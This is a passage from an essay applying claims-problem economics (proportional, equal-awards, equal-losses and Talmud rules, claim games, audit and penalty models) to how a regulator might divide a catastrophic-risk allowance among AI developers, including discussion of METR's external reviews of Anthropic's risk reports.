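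Conditional full compensation protects small claimants in a different way. It requires that a developer receive its full request if the allowance could cover everyone once all larger requests were cut to the size of its own. Chun-Hsien Yeh showed in 2006 that only CEA satisfies both this axiom and claims monotonicity. To see why, suppose B lowered its request to the common level of 66.7 units. It would have to receive all of it. By claims monotonicity, raising the request back to 200 cannot reduce B's award, so B must get at least 66.7 units. The same is true of A and C, and since there are only 200 units, nobody can get more.

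### When everyone asks for the maximum

All of these axioms take the requests as given. In *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012) let claimants choose their requests. In their claim game, each claimant may ask for any amount up to the same limit, and the arbitrator then applies a rule announced in advance. Claimants care only about how much they receive. A Nash equilibrium is a list of requests in which no claimant can gain by changing only its own request.

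Their main theorem is that every equilibrium gives equal awards if the rule distributes the whole estate, treats equals equally and preserves order, meaning that a larger request never gets less than a smaller one.

The argument is simple when the limit is at least as large as the allowance. Suppose the limit is 300 units and three developers share an allowance of 200. A developer that asks for 300 has the largest request, or ties for it, so nobody receives more than it does. Its award is therefore at least the average, which is a third of the allowance, or about 66.7 units. Every developer can guarantee itself that much by asking for 300, so none receives less in equilibrium. Since the three awards can't add up to more than 200, each must be exactly a third of the allowance.

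All four of our rules meet the conditions. When the requests were honest, A's award ranged from 0 to 66.7 units depending on the rule, but in the claim game the choice of rule makes no difference. Under the proportional rule, A could raise its request from 100 to 300 and receive 75 units. B would respond by also asking for 300, and everyone would then get 66.7. A would have doubled its honest award of 33.3, B would get the same 66.7 as under honest requests, and C would have lost a third of its 100 units. A large developer that lobbied for the proportional rule would gain nothing unless somebody also checked the requests.

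Equal division also differs from CEA with honest requests. If A needs only 40 units, CEA gives it 40 when requests are honest, while the claim game gives it 66.7. The authority would license 26.7 more units of risk to A than A could justify, leaving B and C with less than it could have given them.

Ashlagi and colleagues then replace order preservation with claims monotonicity. Equilibrium awards are still always equal with two or three claimants, but they can differ with four or more. For example, suppose four developers share 200 units, each may ask for either 100 or 300, and the authority uses the following odd rule.

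| Developers asking for 300 | Award to each that asks for 100 | Award to each that asks for 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | |
| One | 40 | 80 |
| Two | 60 | 40 |
| Three | 20 | 60 |
| Four | | 50 |

The awards always add up to 200, developers that make equal requests receive equal awards, and a developer that raises its request never receives less. When two developers ask for 100 and two ask for 300, the first pair get 60 units each and the second pair get 40 each. A developer in the first pair would still get 60 if it raised its request, and one in the second pair would still get 40 if it lowered its request. No developer can gain by changing its request, so these requests are an equilibrium even though the awards are unequal.

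The example only works if a developer can change others' awards without changing its own. When one of the first pair raises its request, its own award stays at 60 but its former partner's award drops to 20. Ashlagi and colleagues show that equal division is again the outcome if the rule also satisfies nonbossiness, which forbids this. An authority choosing among our four rules can ignore the exception, because all four preserve order, so the main theorem applies to any number of developers.

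The assumption that every developer faces the same limit matters much more. Suppose the authority limits each developer's request according to the computing power it controls, and the limits are 100, 200 and 300 units. A can no longer match C's request, so it cannot secure a third of the allowance. If each developer requests its limit, the requests are 100, 200 and 300, and the awards again depend on which rule is chosen. Developers would then mainly dispute the limits.

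The effect of an error in the limits depends on the rule. If the authority set them all twice too high, at 200, 400 and 600, the proportional awards would not change, because they depend only on the ratios between the limits. Under CEL, the same error would give the whole allowance to C. An authority that misjudged every limit by the same factor could therefore use the proportional rule safely, though it would still need some evidence to get the ratios right.

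Barry O'Neill's own claim game, from his 1982 paper, also starts from unequal entitlements. As Thomson describes it, the estate consists of distinct units, each claimant stakes as many of them as its claim allows, and claimants who stake the same unit share it equally. Suppose there are 300 units and A, B and C may stake 100, 200 and 300. C stakes every unit. A and B do best by staking different units, so A shares 100 units with C, and B shares the other 200 with C. The awards are 50, 100 and 150.

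These are the Talmud awards. *Claim games for estate division problems* (2019) extends the game to other ways of sharing the contested parts. It finds that when the entitlements add up to at most twice the estate, equilibria always exist and their outcomes always include the Talmud and random arrival awards. Atlamaz, Berden and colleagues (2008), in *Non-cooperative solutions for claims problems*, constructed variations that end in proportional division. Strategic behaviour therefore need not lead to equal awards, but in these games each claimant's entitlement has already been established, and our authority lacks that information.

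### Developers that want no more than they need

Claimants in Ashlagi and colleagues' game always want more, but the incentive to exaggerate is different if a developer can receive too much. Economists call preferences single-peaked when a person has one ideal amount, the peak, and is worse off the further the award is from it in either direction. For example, a retailer who can sell only 40 cartons of milk before they spoil would rather receive 40 than 60.

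The uniform rule is a well-known solution for such claimants. When the stated peaks add up to more than the amount available, it is CEA with those peaks as requests. When they add up to less, each claimant receives its stated peak or a common level, whichever is larger, because the model requires the whole amount to be allocated. An authority dividing risk could leave a surplus unused, so only shortages matter here.

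Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that the uniform rule is what economists call strategy-proof, meaning that telling the truth is always optimal, whatever the others report. In a shortage, a developer whose peak is below the common level already receives exactly what it wants. A developer whose peak is above the common level receives that level, and asking for more would not change its award, while asking for less could only reduce it. Sprumont and later Stephen Ching showed that the uniform rule is the only strategy-proof rule that is also efficient and treats identical claimants alike (recounted in Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2024, *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules*).

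Single-peaked preferences remove the weakness we found earlier in CEA. If A needs 40 units and would be worse off with 66.7, it has no reason to ask for 100.

They do not remove the problem under the other rules, because a developer that receives less than its peak still wants more. If B and C are honest, A can get its full 100 units under the proportional rule by asking for 500, which is half of the new total of 1,000. Under CEL it needs to ask for only 300. Each developer then receives 200 units less than it requested, so A and C get 100 each and B gets nothing.

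Developers might not notice such opportunities. Arribillaga and Bonifacio call a false report an obvious manipulation if its worst possible result is better than the worst possible result of telling the truth. They show that the proportional rule and the equivalent of CEL both allow obvious manipulation, but their proof uses a surplus, where two claimants together want only a third of the amount available, and the false report is an understatement. In a shortage, other developers can push A's proportional award close to zero with huge requests, whatever A asks for, so exaggerating does not improve A's worst case. The result is therefore weak evidence about developers that ask for too much.

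The same paper describes a family of "simple" rules that give the authority some extra freedom and allow no obvious manipulation. In a shortage, a claimant that wants no more than an equal share gets all it wants, and everyone else gets something between an equal share and its request. Suppose A needs 40 units, while B and C request 200 and 300. The authority gives A its 40 and sets aside 66.7 each for B and C. It can then divide the remaining 26.7 in proportion to their unmet requests, which brings B to 76.4 and C to 83.6. B and C could still gain by exaggerating, but only at each other's expense and only within those 26.7 units. The advantage is that C gets slightly more for its larger need than it would under CEA.

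### Would a developer turn down extra risk?

Sprumont's theorem is about claimants' peaks, the amounts they most want, which may be more than they could justify. Arribillaga and Bonifacio allow infinite peaks. A developer with an infinite peak could truthfully ask for as much as possible, and the theorem would still hold. If every developer had an infinite peak, they would share the allowance equally and the authority would learn nothing about their true claims. The uniform rule would reveal true claims only if each developer's peak equaled its true claim.

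There are good reasons to doubt that it would. An unused licence to impose risk does not spoil. A developer that needs 40 units might still like 60, to save on safeguards or to keep a reserve in case its next system turned out more dangerous than expected. There might still be a peak where extra allowance saved no more money or time, but it could be far above the true claim.

If developers can sell their awards, their preferences no longer have a peak. Under CEA, A could ask for 100 units, keep the 40 it needs and sell the other 26.7 to B and C, which would have received them free if A had asked for only 40. The authority could ban sales and let unused awards expire each year. It could also charge for each unit held, so that developers would not request units worth less to them than the charge.

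Such measures would do less against developers that ask for more in order to hold back their competitors. Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, studies a similar problem among retailers who buy from one supplier and compete for the same customers. He looks for rules under which honest orders remain an equilibrium however the retailers compete. Under such a rule, when the supplier has enough for everyone's true needs, no single retailer can reduce the others' supplies by ordering too much.

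Suppose A, B and C need 40, 70 and 90 units, which add up to the allowance of 200. If all three request what they need, they all receive it. If A requests 100, CEA gives each of them 66.7. A has no use for its extra 26.7 units, but C is 23.3 short and may have to cancel a system that would have competed with A's. CEA prevents this only if all three have the same needs, because the common level then equals what each needs.

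A weighted version of CEA could protect developers with unequal needs. With weights of 40, 70 and 90, A would receive 40 units however much it asked for. But the authority would have to know the ratio of the true needs before it saw any requests. Yamamoto proves that with three or more claimants, no rule works for more than a negligible set of ratios, so if the ratio were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, any given rule would have zero probability of offering full protection.

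This standard is demanding because it covers every form of competition, including one in which a developer would sacrifice a great deal just to harm a rival. Rules that fail it may work well enough when rivalry is mild. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and often to be first with a new capability, so it would be unwise to assume that they don't care how much of the allowance their rivals receive.

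### What happens when retailers order too much

Supply chains provide the best evidence on unchecked requests. A supplier with too little stock has to divide it among retailers, who know their own demand better than the supplier does. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) compares three ways of dividing the stock. In a shortage, proportional allocation is our proportional rule, linear allocation cuts every order by the same amount, as the equal-losses rule (CEL) does, and uniform allocation is the equal-awards rule (CEA).

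Under proportional and linear allocation, retailers receive less than they order whenever stock is short, so they order more than they want. If stock turns out to be plentiful, they are left with too much. Lariviere and Cachon found that there may be no equilibrium, in which case a retailer can justify any order above what it wants, however large. Under uniform allocation, there is always exactly one equilibrium, in which every retailer orders what it wants.

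An equilibrium can fail to exist, as it does for our developers if the authority uses the proportional rule and sets no limit on requests. B wants 200 units, the whole allowance. It gets less than that as long as anyone else requests anything, so it always gains by asking for more. C is in the same position. Whatever the two request, each would prefer to have asked for more, so the requests never settle. A common limit would stop the escalation, but only because everyone would end up asking for the limit.

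Honest orders do not necessarily make retailers better off. *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, a second paper by Cachon and Lariviere, shows that no method that induces retailers to order truthfully can also maximize their total profits. Switching to a truthful method can even reduce profits for both the supplier and the retailers. The example of B and C suggests one reason. Under CEA, they can safely reveal that they need 200 and 300 units because the authority gives each of them 66.7 whether or not they exaggerate. The authority gets honest figures by ignoring how far they exceed the common level, so it cannot give C more than A even if C would put the additional units to much better use.

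Experiments suggest that the uniform rule makes people more honest, but far from completely honest. Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz published laboratory tests in 2022, which Gürbüz describes in an article for the Zaragoza Logistics Center. The tests were prompted by a large Western European dairy company that was dividing its stock proportionally. Participants in Amsterdam and Tilburg played retailers who knew their own demand and ordered from a central warehouse under each of the three rules, during both shortages and surpluses.

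Participants ordered their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule, but less than 10% of the time under the proportional and linear rules. False orders were also closer to true demand under the uniform rule, and it allocated stock correctly more often, which raised profits.

More than half of the orders were false even under a rule that made honesty the best strategy. Under all three rules, participants misstated their orders when they expected a shortage or a surplus, and they relied heavily on what had happened in the most recent round. Their orders became less truthful over time as they learned that others were misstating theirs too. Gürbüz reports that participants who misreported under the proportional and linear rules thought they were gaining an advantage, but their profits fell on average.

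*Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* models proportional division of a supplier's stock among retailers who differ in how many steps ahead they think about one another's orders. The model predicts larger orders when the supplier has less stock or when there are fewer retailers, and experiments with paid participants confirmed both predictions. Retailers who reasoned a moderate number of steps ahead earned the highest profits. A tight risk allowance shared by a few leading AI developers would combine the two conditions that led to larger orders.

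The figure of 45% is probably too optimistic for AI developers. The retailers lost money on goods they could not sell, so they had a reason not to over-order even though nobody checked their orders. A developer would have no such reason to avoid requesting more allowance than it needs unless the authority created one. The retailers also belonged to a single distribution system and had no rivals whose supplies they wanted to reduce.

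## Audits, penalties and the cost of honest proof

An authority that cannot trust requests can check them and punish developers that lied, but checking is expensive. Two papers from November 2026 examine which rule makes honesty easiest to secure, and they reach opposite conclusions about constrained equal awards (CEA). Ertemel proves that CEA needs fewer audits than any other rule. Zumer and colleagues prove that CEA can guarantee truthful requests only if proving an honest request costs nothing, and that a rule related to the Talmud rule can guarantee them across a much wider range of costs.

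### The smallest possible gain from a lie

In Ertemel's model, every claimant has the same certified part, L, which nobody disputes. Some claimants are entitled to a higher total, H, but only the claimant knows whether it is one of them. The model is inspired by the trusts that compensate asbestos victims. A claimant who meets standard medical and exposure criteria gets a scheduled value through a quick review, and one whose case has special features can ask for an individual review.

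Each claimant reports either L or H, and the authority may audit anyone who reports H. An audit always reveals the truth. If the claimant lied, the authority cuts its request to L and imposes a penalty p. An honest claimant loses nothing. The penalty is in the same units as the awards, so a penalty of p = 26.7 hurts a developer as much as losing 26.7 units of allowance.

Suppose L is 40 units, H is 100 and the allowance is 200. The three certified parts use 120 units, which leaves R = 80 to share among developers that report H. Ertemel considers every rule that treats equals equally, never gives anyone more than it requested and uses as much of the allowance as the requests permit.

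Suppose m developers report H and the requests exceed the allowance. Under any such rule, any of them that needs only L gains at least R/m by lying. Nobody who reports L receives more than L, so the m high reporters share at least mL + R, and equal treatment gives each of them at least L + R/m. Each would have received at most L by reporting L. If all three developers report high, one that needs only 40 units gains at least 80 / 3 = 26.7 units by asking for 100.

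CEA keeps the gain at this minimum because it always gives low reporters their full claims. The other rules also cut low reporters' awards, which makes an honest low report less attractive.

### How often to audit

Let g be the gain from lying and q the probability of an audit. A liar keeps g with probability 1 − q and loses p with probability q, so lying does not pay if

(1 − q) × g ≤ q × p, or equivalently q ≥ g / (g + p).

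The next table applies this to a developer that needs 40 units when the other two report 100, with p = 26.7.

| Rule | Award if it reports 100 | Award if it reports 40 | Gain from lying | Minimum audit probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 66.7 | 40 | 26.7 | 0.50 |
| Proportional | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.556 |
| CEL | 66.7 | 26.7 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Talmud | 66.7 | 26.7 | 40 | 0.60 |

With three high reports, the authority must carry out at least 1.5 audits on average under the equal-awards rule, 1.67 under the proportional rule and 1.8 under the equal-losses and Talmud rules.

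Ertemel proves that CEA is the only rule that needs the fewest audits for every possible list of reports. The authority can therefore choose the rule without guessing how many developers really need 100 units. If two developers report 100 units, the gain under CEA is 40 units and the audit probability rises to 0.60. If only one does, the requests add up to 180 units, every rule grants them in full, and the gain is 60 units. The authority must then audit that developer with a probability of 0.69, so a lone high request is the most likely to be audited.

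CEA needs only a tenth fewer audits than the proportional rule when all three report high, and the size of the penalty matters far more than the choice of rule. With a penalty ten times as large, the minimum audit probabilities under the two rules drop to 0.09 and 0.11. A small penalty raises them. If a unit of allowance were worth $10 million to a developer, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation under California's SB-53 would equal a tenth of a unit, and under either rule the authority would have to audit each high request with a probability above 99%.

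In theory, an enormous penalty makes audits almost unnecessary. Ertemel assumes that institutions limit the penalty, and shows that the equal-awards rule (CEA) is still the best rule if the fine cannot exceed the award that a caught liar would keep.

### Why CEA's audits must be all or none

An audit probability of 0.50 is enough under CEA only if the authority audits either all of the high reporters or none of them.

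Suppose the authority tossed a separate coin for each developer to decide whether to audit it, and all three developers need 40 units but report 100. A liar that escapes its own audit then gains when its rivals are caught. CEA gives it 80 units if the authority cuts one rival's request to 40, and 100 if it cuts both. On average, a liar that escapes receives 81.7 units. One that is caught receives 40, which the penalty reduces to 13.3. Lying therefore yields 47.5 units on average, compared with 40 for honesty.

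If one coin toss decides the audits for all developers, a liar that escapes knows that its rivals have escaped too. The liar receives either 66.7 or 13.3 units, with an average of exactly 40, so on average it neither gains nor loses by lying. The authority would therefore want to audit slightly more often, to make honesty the better choice. Separate coin tosses can also deter lies, but each developer would then have about a 63% chance of being audited, and the expected number of audits would rise from 1.5 to 1.9.

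### When honest developers pay as well

Honest claimants bear no costs in Ertemel's model. In a real court they have to collect evidence and pay lawyers, and Zumer and colleagues add these costs to the claims problem. A claimant pays a rate pᵀ for each true unit of its request and a rate pᶠ, which is at least as high, for each false unit. If A truly needs 100 units and requests 150, with rates of 0.1 and 0.7, it pays 10 for the true part and 35 for the false part. The higher rate can include expected fines. For example, a one-in-ten chance of an audit and a fine of 7 units per false unit give an expected fine of 0.7 per false unit.

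Claimants may request at most the whole allowance, so C's request of 300 counts as 200, and the three requests become 100, 200 and 200. The true claims must also add up to more than the allowance. Otherwise, every rule would grant each additional unit requested until the allowance ran out, and a developer would always be tempted to ask for whatever the others had left.

The key quantity in this model is the marginal gain, the extra award a claimant receives per extra unit requested. Under the proportional rule, A receives 40 units for its request of 100 and would receive 40.32 for a request of 101, so its marginal gain is about 0.32.

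A developer that drops the last unit of an honest request saves pᵀ and loses its marginal gain. It has no reason to do so if pᵀ is at most the marginal gain. A developer that adds a false unit pays pᶠ and receives the marginal gain, which is not worthwhile if pᶠ is at least that large. The authority has to set both rates without knowing what the developers will request, so the conditions must hold everywhere:

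- pᵀ must be no higher than the smallest marginal gain the rule ever produces;
- pᶠ must be no lower than the largest.

Zumer and colleagues prove that telling the truth is a best response under a rule if and only if both conditions hold. The conditions cover large lies as well as small ones, because the gain from a large lie is the sum of the gains from each of its units.

### Why three familiar rules need free proof

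Under the proportional rule, a developer's marginal gain is the allowance times the others' requests, divided by the square of all requests:

E × (S − cᵢ) / S².

Suppose C requests 200 units and the other two together request 1. Requesting another unit would bring C only 0.005 units, because it already gets nearly everything. If proving a unit cost even 1% of what a unit of allowance is worth, C would prefer to leave some of its true claim unproved. At the other extreme, if A requests 2 units and its rivals together request 199, requesting another unit would bring A 0.985 units. More extreme examples can bring this gain as close to 0 or 1 as we like. The proportional rule therefore guarantees truthful requests only if honest proof is free and a false unit costs at least as much as a unit of allowance is worth.

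CEA has the same limits for a simpler reason. A developer's marginal gain from requesting another unit is 1 below the common level, because it receives the whole unit, and 0 above it. If B needs 200 units and the common level is 66.7, B gets the same award whether it proves 200 units or 66.7. If proof costs 0.1 per unit, B can save 13.3 by proving only 66.7.

Zumer and colleagues count B's low request as a failure of truthfulness, and the authority would learn less about B's plans, but every developer would still receive 66.7 units. If all three developers proved only that much, they would spend the equivalent of 20 units on proof, instead of the 50 that full honesty would cost them. An authority that cared more about the awards than the information could accept this, provided developers could predict the common level. It would still have to ensure that each falsely claimed unit cost a developer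 as much as a unit of allowance is worth, to stop one that needs 40 units from asking for 66.7.

Constrained equal losses (CEL) fails with three or more claimants because it can leave a small claimant with nothing. If B and C each request 200 units, A receives nothing until its request passes 100, so a developer that truly needs 50 would save money by not applying. However, the largest marginal gain is lower under CEL than under the other two rules. With three claimants, it is two thirds of a unit per extra unit requested, because each extra unit raises the common loss by a third of a unit.

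### The best any rule can do

Two examples show why no rule can bring both limits to an ideal level. If all three developers request 200 units, at least one receives no more than 66.7. A request for nothing receives nothing, so that developer's average gain is at most one third of a unit per unit requested, and the smallest gain cannot be higher than this average. If all three instead request 100 units, at least one receives 66.7 or more. Its average gain is at least two thirds, so the largest gain cannot be lower than two thirds.

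By the same argument, with N claimants, honest proof may cost at most 1/N per unit and a false unit must cost at least 1 − 1/N. A rule that reaches both limits works for the widest possible range of costs. Zumer and colleagues show that the member of the TAL-θ family with θ = 1/N does so. For three developers this is TAL-1/3, which gives A 33.3 units and B and C 83.3 each.

These rules switch from equalising awards to equalising losses. While a rule equalises awards, a developer at the common level gains nothing by proving a larger claim. Setting θ = 1/N avoids this problem, because N requests that are each no larger than the allowance cannot add up to more than N times the allowance, so TAL-1/N never has to equalise awards. A higher θ would bring the problem back. With a lower θ, a small claimant would receive only the fraction θ of each unit it proved, so proving its claim would be worthwhile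 only at a lower cost of proof.

For three developers, the marginal gains compare as follows.

| Rule | Smallest marginal gain | Largest marginal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 |
| CEA | 0 | 1 |
| CEL | 0 | 2/3 |
| Talmud | 0 | 2/3 |
| TAL-1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Random arrival | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Zumer and colleagues leave open whether any other rule matches TAL-1/N when there are three or more claimants. Random arrival does, as the last row shows. With three developers, each is first in one third of the queues and receives everything it requests, so in at least those queues requesting an extra unit brings a full extra unit. Each is last in another third and gets only what the others leave, so there an extra unit requested brings nothing. The average gain over all queues is therefore between one third and two thirds of a unit. By the same reasoning, the bounds for N claimants are 1/N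 and 1 − 1/N.

The two rules give the same awards in our example but can differ in other cases. For requests of 60, 60 and 180 units, TAL-1/3 gives 26.7, 26.7 and 146.7, while random arrival gives 33.3, 33.3 and 133.3. Both rules can violate consistency. If C leaves with its 83.3 units in our example, θ rises to one half because only two developers remain. A's award from the remaining 116.7 units then rises from 33.3 to 50, as it does under random arrival. An authority using TAL-1/N could avoid this by keeping θ at one third until the next full division.

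With two claimants, TAL-1/2 is concede-and-divide, and each extra unit requested brings exactly half a unit. Truthful requests are then a best response even if supporting a false unit costs the same as proving a true one, provided that both cost half the value of a unit. The range of costs that makes truth a best response narrows quickly as claimants are added. With twenty developers, proving a true unit may cost at most 5% of a unit's value, and supporting a false one must cost at least 95%.

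That is a problem because the two rates tend to rise together. Demanding more documents or investigating for longer burdens honest developers as well as liars. Under TAL-1/N, the honest rate can be up to 1/(N − 1) of the false rate, which is a half for three developers and a nineteenth for twenty. Under the proportional rule and CEA, the honest rate must be zero.

Even a cost of proof that TAL-1/N can tolerate may use up most of what claimants are awarded. At the limit of one third per unit, A would spend the equivalent of 33.3 units to prove its claim of 100 and receive an award of 33.3. The three developers together would spend 166.7 to obtain 200. Zumer and colleagues prove that TAL-1/N still leaves claimants with the largest total net benefit possible under truthful reporting, because it allows the authority to set the lowest false rate.

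### Why the two verdicts differ

The papers are consistent because different parties bear the cost of proof in each. In Ertemel's model, the authority pays for audits, and an honest developer loses nothing when it is investigated. Honest proof is therefore free in Zumer and colleagues' terms, which is the only case where they find no fault with CEA's treatment of honest claims.

They also allow different lies. Suppose the developer that needs 40 units, while its rivals request 100 each, faces a penalty of 0.5 for every false unit. In Ertemel's model it can lie only by asking for 100. Under CEA it would gain 26.7 but incur a penalty of 30 for its 60 false units, so it stays honest. Under the proportional rule it would gain 33.3 and under CEL 40, so it would lie. If it may request any amount, CEA loses this advantage, because the developer can ask for 66.7 units and gain the same 26.7 with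 a penalty of only 13.3. CEA deters a large exaggeration because it leaves most of the false units unawarded, but it awards a small exaggeration in full.

Ertemel minimises the number of audits for a given penalty and list of reports. Zumer and colleagues look for a rule that keeps developers honest under as many combinations of cost rates as possible, whatever the requests. An authority that could sort developers into a few standard categories, and paid for the checks itself, would have good reason to prefer CEA. The argument for TAL-1/N or random arrival would be stronger if developers submitted finely graded forecasts and paid for their own evaluations. AI risk seems closer to the case with finely graded forecasts, since a developer can shade an estimate by 10% far more easily than it can invent a new category of need.

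### What could an auditor check?

Both models assume that a true claim exists and that somebody could establish it. But a developer's request rests on a forecast of how likely its system is to cause a catastrophe, and waiting to see whether one happens would hardly help to check that forecast. A developer that imposes 100 units of risk has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century, and one that imposes 300 has about a 3% chance, so a century without a catastrophe would barely distinguish them.

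The closest thing to an audit of such a forecast is the outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) into a chain of claims and grades them in words. For example, it rates severe and pervasive unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". An authority dividing an allowance would have to turn those words into numbers. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. In our units these are 10,000 and 10, a gap of about fifty times the whole allowance.

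METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

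Ertemel's theorem requires the auditor to tell an L from an H without error, which an auditor in that position cannot do. The review was admittedly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

More access has not removed the uncertainty. In November METR published a deeper assessment, for which Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the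 evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides remained very unsure how to combine it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an attempt to judge how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. This ought to be easier than estimating the yearly probability of an event that has never happened, but the judgement was still close. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 but said the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a fine depended on whether the true figure was above 2, no evaluator could impose it with much confidence.

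Audits can also end without determining whether a forecast was true or false. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, though a poorly supported conclusion could still be correct. An authority would need to decide whether a developer in that situation should pay the penalty, lose the unsupported part of its request or try again. The theorems don't help with this decision because such cases never occur in their models.

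### Who the auditors are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access comparable to that of employees. The company argues that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should hold no equity in the firm they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto METR's published conclusions.

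OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also includes outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire these auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

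An authority dividing an allowance could use such people, but on different terms. Redactions are a problem especially for the losers. If C's request survives an audit and B's award is smaller as a result, B will want to see why, but the evidence may be what C least wants a competitor to read. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The authority's own staff would have to see all the evidence, and B would have to trust them.

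SE Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, is too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and has no power that Anthropic could not take away. The essay appeared a month before the new access began, so it does not cover how that access has worked, but the point about power still holds for any arrangement that a company enters voluntarily. In Ertemel's model, the authority decides when to audit and the developer cannot refuse. A legislature would have to create that power, along with the penalty.

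### Which assumptions fail

The assumption that audits are perfect matters most. Suppose an audit catches a lie 80% of the time and wrongly convicts an honest developer 10% of the time. Under CEA with three high reports, the audit probability must rise from 0.50 to 0.625 to deter lies. A developer that truly needs 100 units, and whose rivals' requests stand, then loses an average of 3.3 units to wrongful convictions.

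A bigger fine does not reduce that loss. It would let the authority audit less often, but each wrongly convicted developer would pay a larger fine, and the two effects cancel exactly. The expected loss is always the gain from lying multiplied by the rate at which auditors convict honest developers and divided by the rate at which they catch liars, here 26.7 × 0.1 / 0.8. Ertemel's model leaves out this loss, which revives the concern of Zumer and colleagues that honest developers will ask for too little. If auditors convicted honest developers as often as they caught liars, a developer that needed 100 units would expect to do no better by asking for 100 than by asking for 40.

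Ertemel's certified part has no obvious counterpart for AI either. An asbestos trust has schedules based on decades of claims, but nobody has a schedule of the risk that a standard AI system carries. Without one, the authority could not promise every developer a safe minimum that needs no audit. All-or-none audits would also be hard to staff, because the authority would need enough qualified people to investigate every developer at once but would have no investigations for them at other times. Embedded assessors work continuously and follow up what they find, and Ertemel warns that adaptive or imperfect audits may favour a different rule.

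The model of Zumer and colleagues makes the doubtful assumption that costs rise in proportion to the request. Much of the work of evaluating an AI system is probably the same whether the developer asks for 100 units or 300. If the cost of proof were fixed regardless of the number of units, the honest rate would be close to zero, and the main objection to the proportional rule and CEA would be much weaker. But a fixed cost could discourage developers from applying. Under the proportional rule, A receives 40 units for an honest request of 100 when B's and C's requests count as 200 each, so A would not apply if an evaluation cost the equivalent of 50 units. Zumer and colleagues name fixed fees as a question for future work.

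METR checks whether Anthropic has understated its risk, whereas a developer seeking a larger award would overstate it. The authority could discourage overstatement by holding each developer to its own estimate. If C justified a request for 300 units by describing a dangerous system and then received 66.7, it would have to show what it had changed to reduce the risk. It could not run the same system and claim that the risk had always been 66.7.

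However, fines for overstating risk could do harm. Researchers who are pessimistic about their own company's systems may be honestly mistaken, and an auditor could not easily distinguish their caution from an attempt to get a bigger award. Developers afraid of being fined would learn to suppress pessimistic estimates, the ones a safety authority most needs to hear.

The authority might do better to audit facts and leave the forecasting to a public formula. It could check how much computing power a developer plans to use, which safeguards are in place and whether the evaluations ran as described. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a related point in EconoTimes' report, that repeatable tests matter as well as access. If two teams can run the same test and get the same result, their audit is much closer to the kind the theorems assume. The formula would then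 convert these facts into units of risk, much as the multipliers in Christoph's permit scheme would. Developers could still lie about the inputs, but auditors could catch them. Developers could no longer gain by misreporting a probability, though they would have good reason to lobby over the formula, and auditing them would not reveal errors in it.

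## Where risk differs from money in a bankruptcy

Even if audits worked and every request were honest, the four rules would still treat risk like money that a bankrupt firm owes. Several assumptions in O'Neill's model fit debts better than risks. An authority can correct for most of them, but each correction has a drawback.

### What a developer is owed

A creditor has a right to get back the money it lent, but a developer that asks for 300 units of risk has lent the public nothing, and the people it would endanger have not consented.

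In the philosopher John Broome's theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and a claim is a duty that somebody owes the claimant. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that needing something doesn't always create a claim to it. A cook who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but on hardly anyone else.

A developer's request could mix rights, needs and wishes, and only the rights resemble debts. The developer might have a right to some units if the authority had already licensed a system and the developer had spent money relying on the licence. It might need others to carry out a valuable project, and wish for the rest to save money on safeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes doubts about whether needs are objective and whether they create obligations.

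*On Fairness and Claims* (2012) argues that if fairness were only the proportional satisfaction of claims, it could not guide us in distributing goods that nobody is owed. An allowance of risk seems to be such a good. On that account of fairness, giving a developer none of the allowance would not be unfair.

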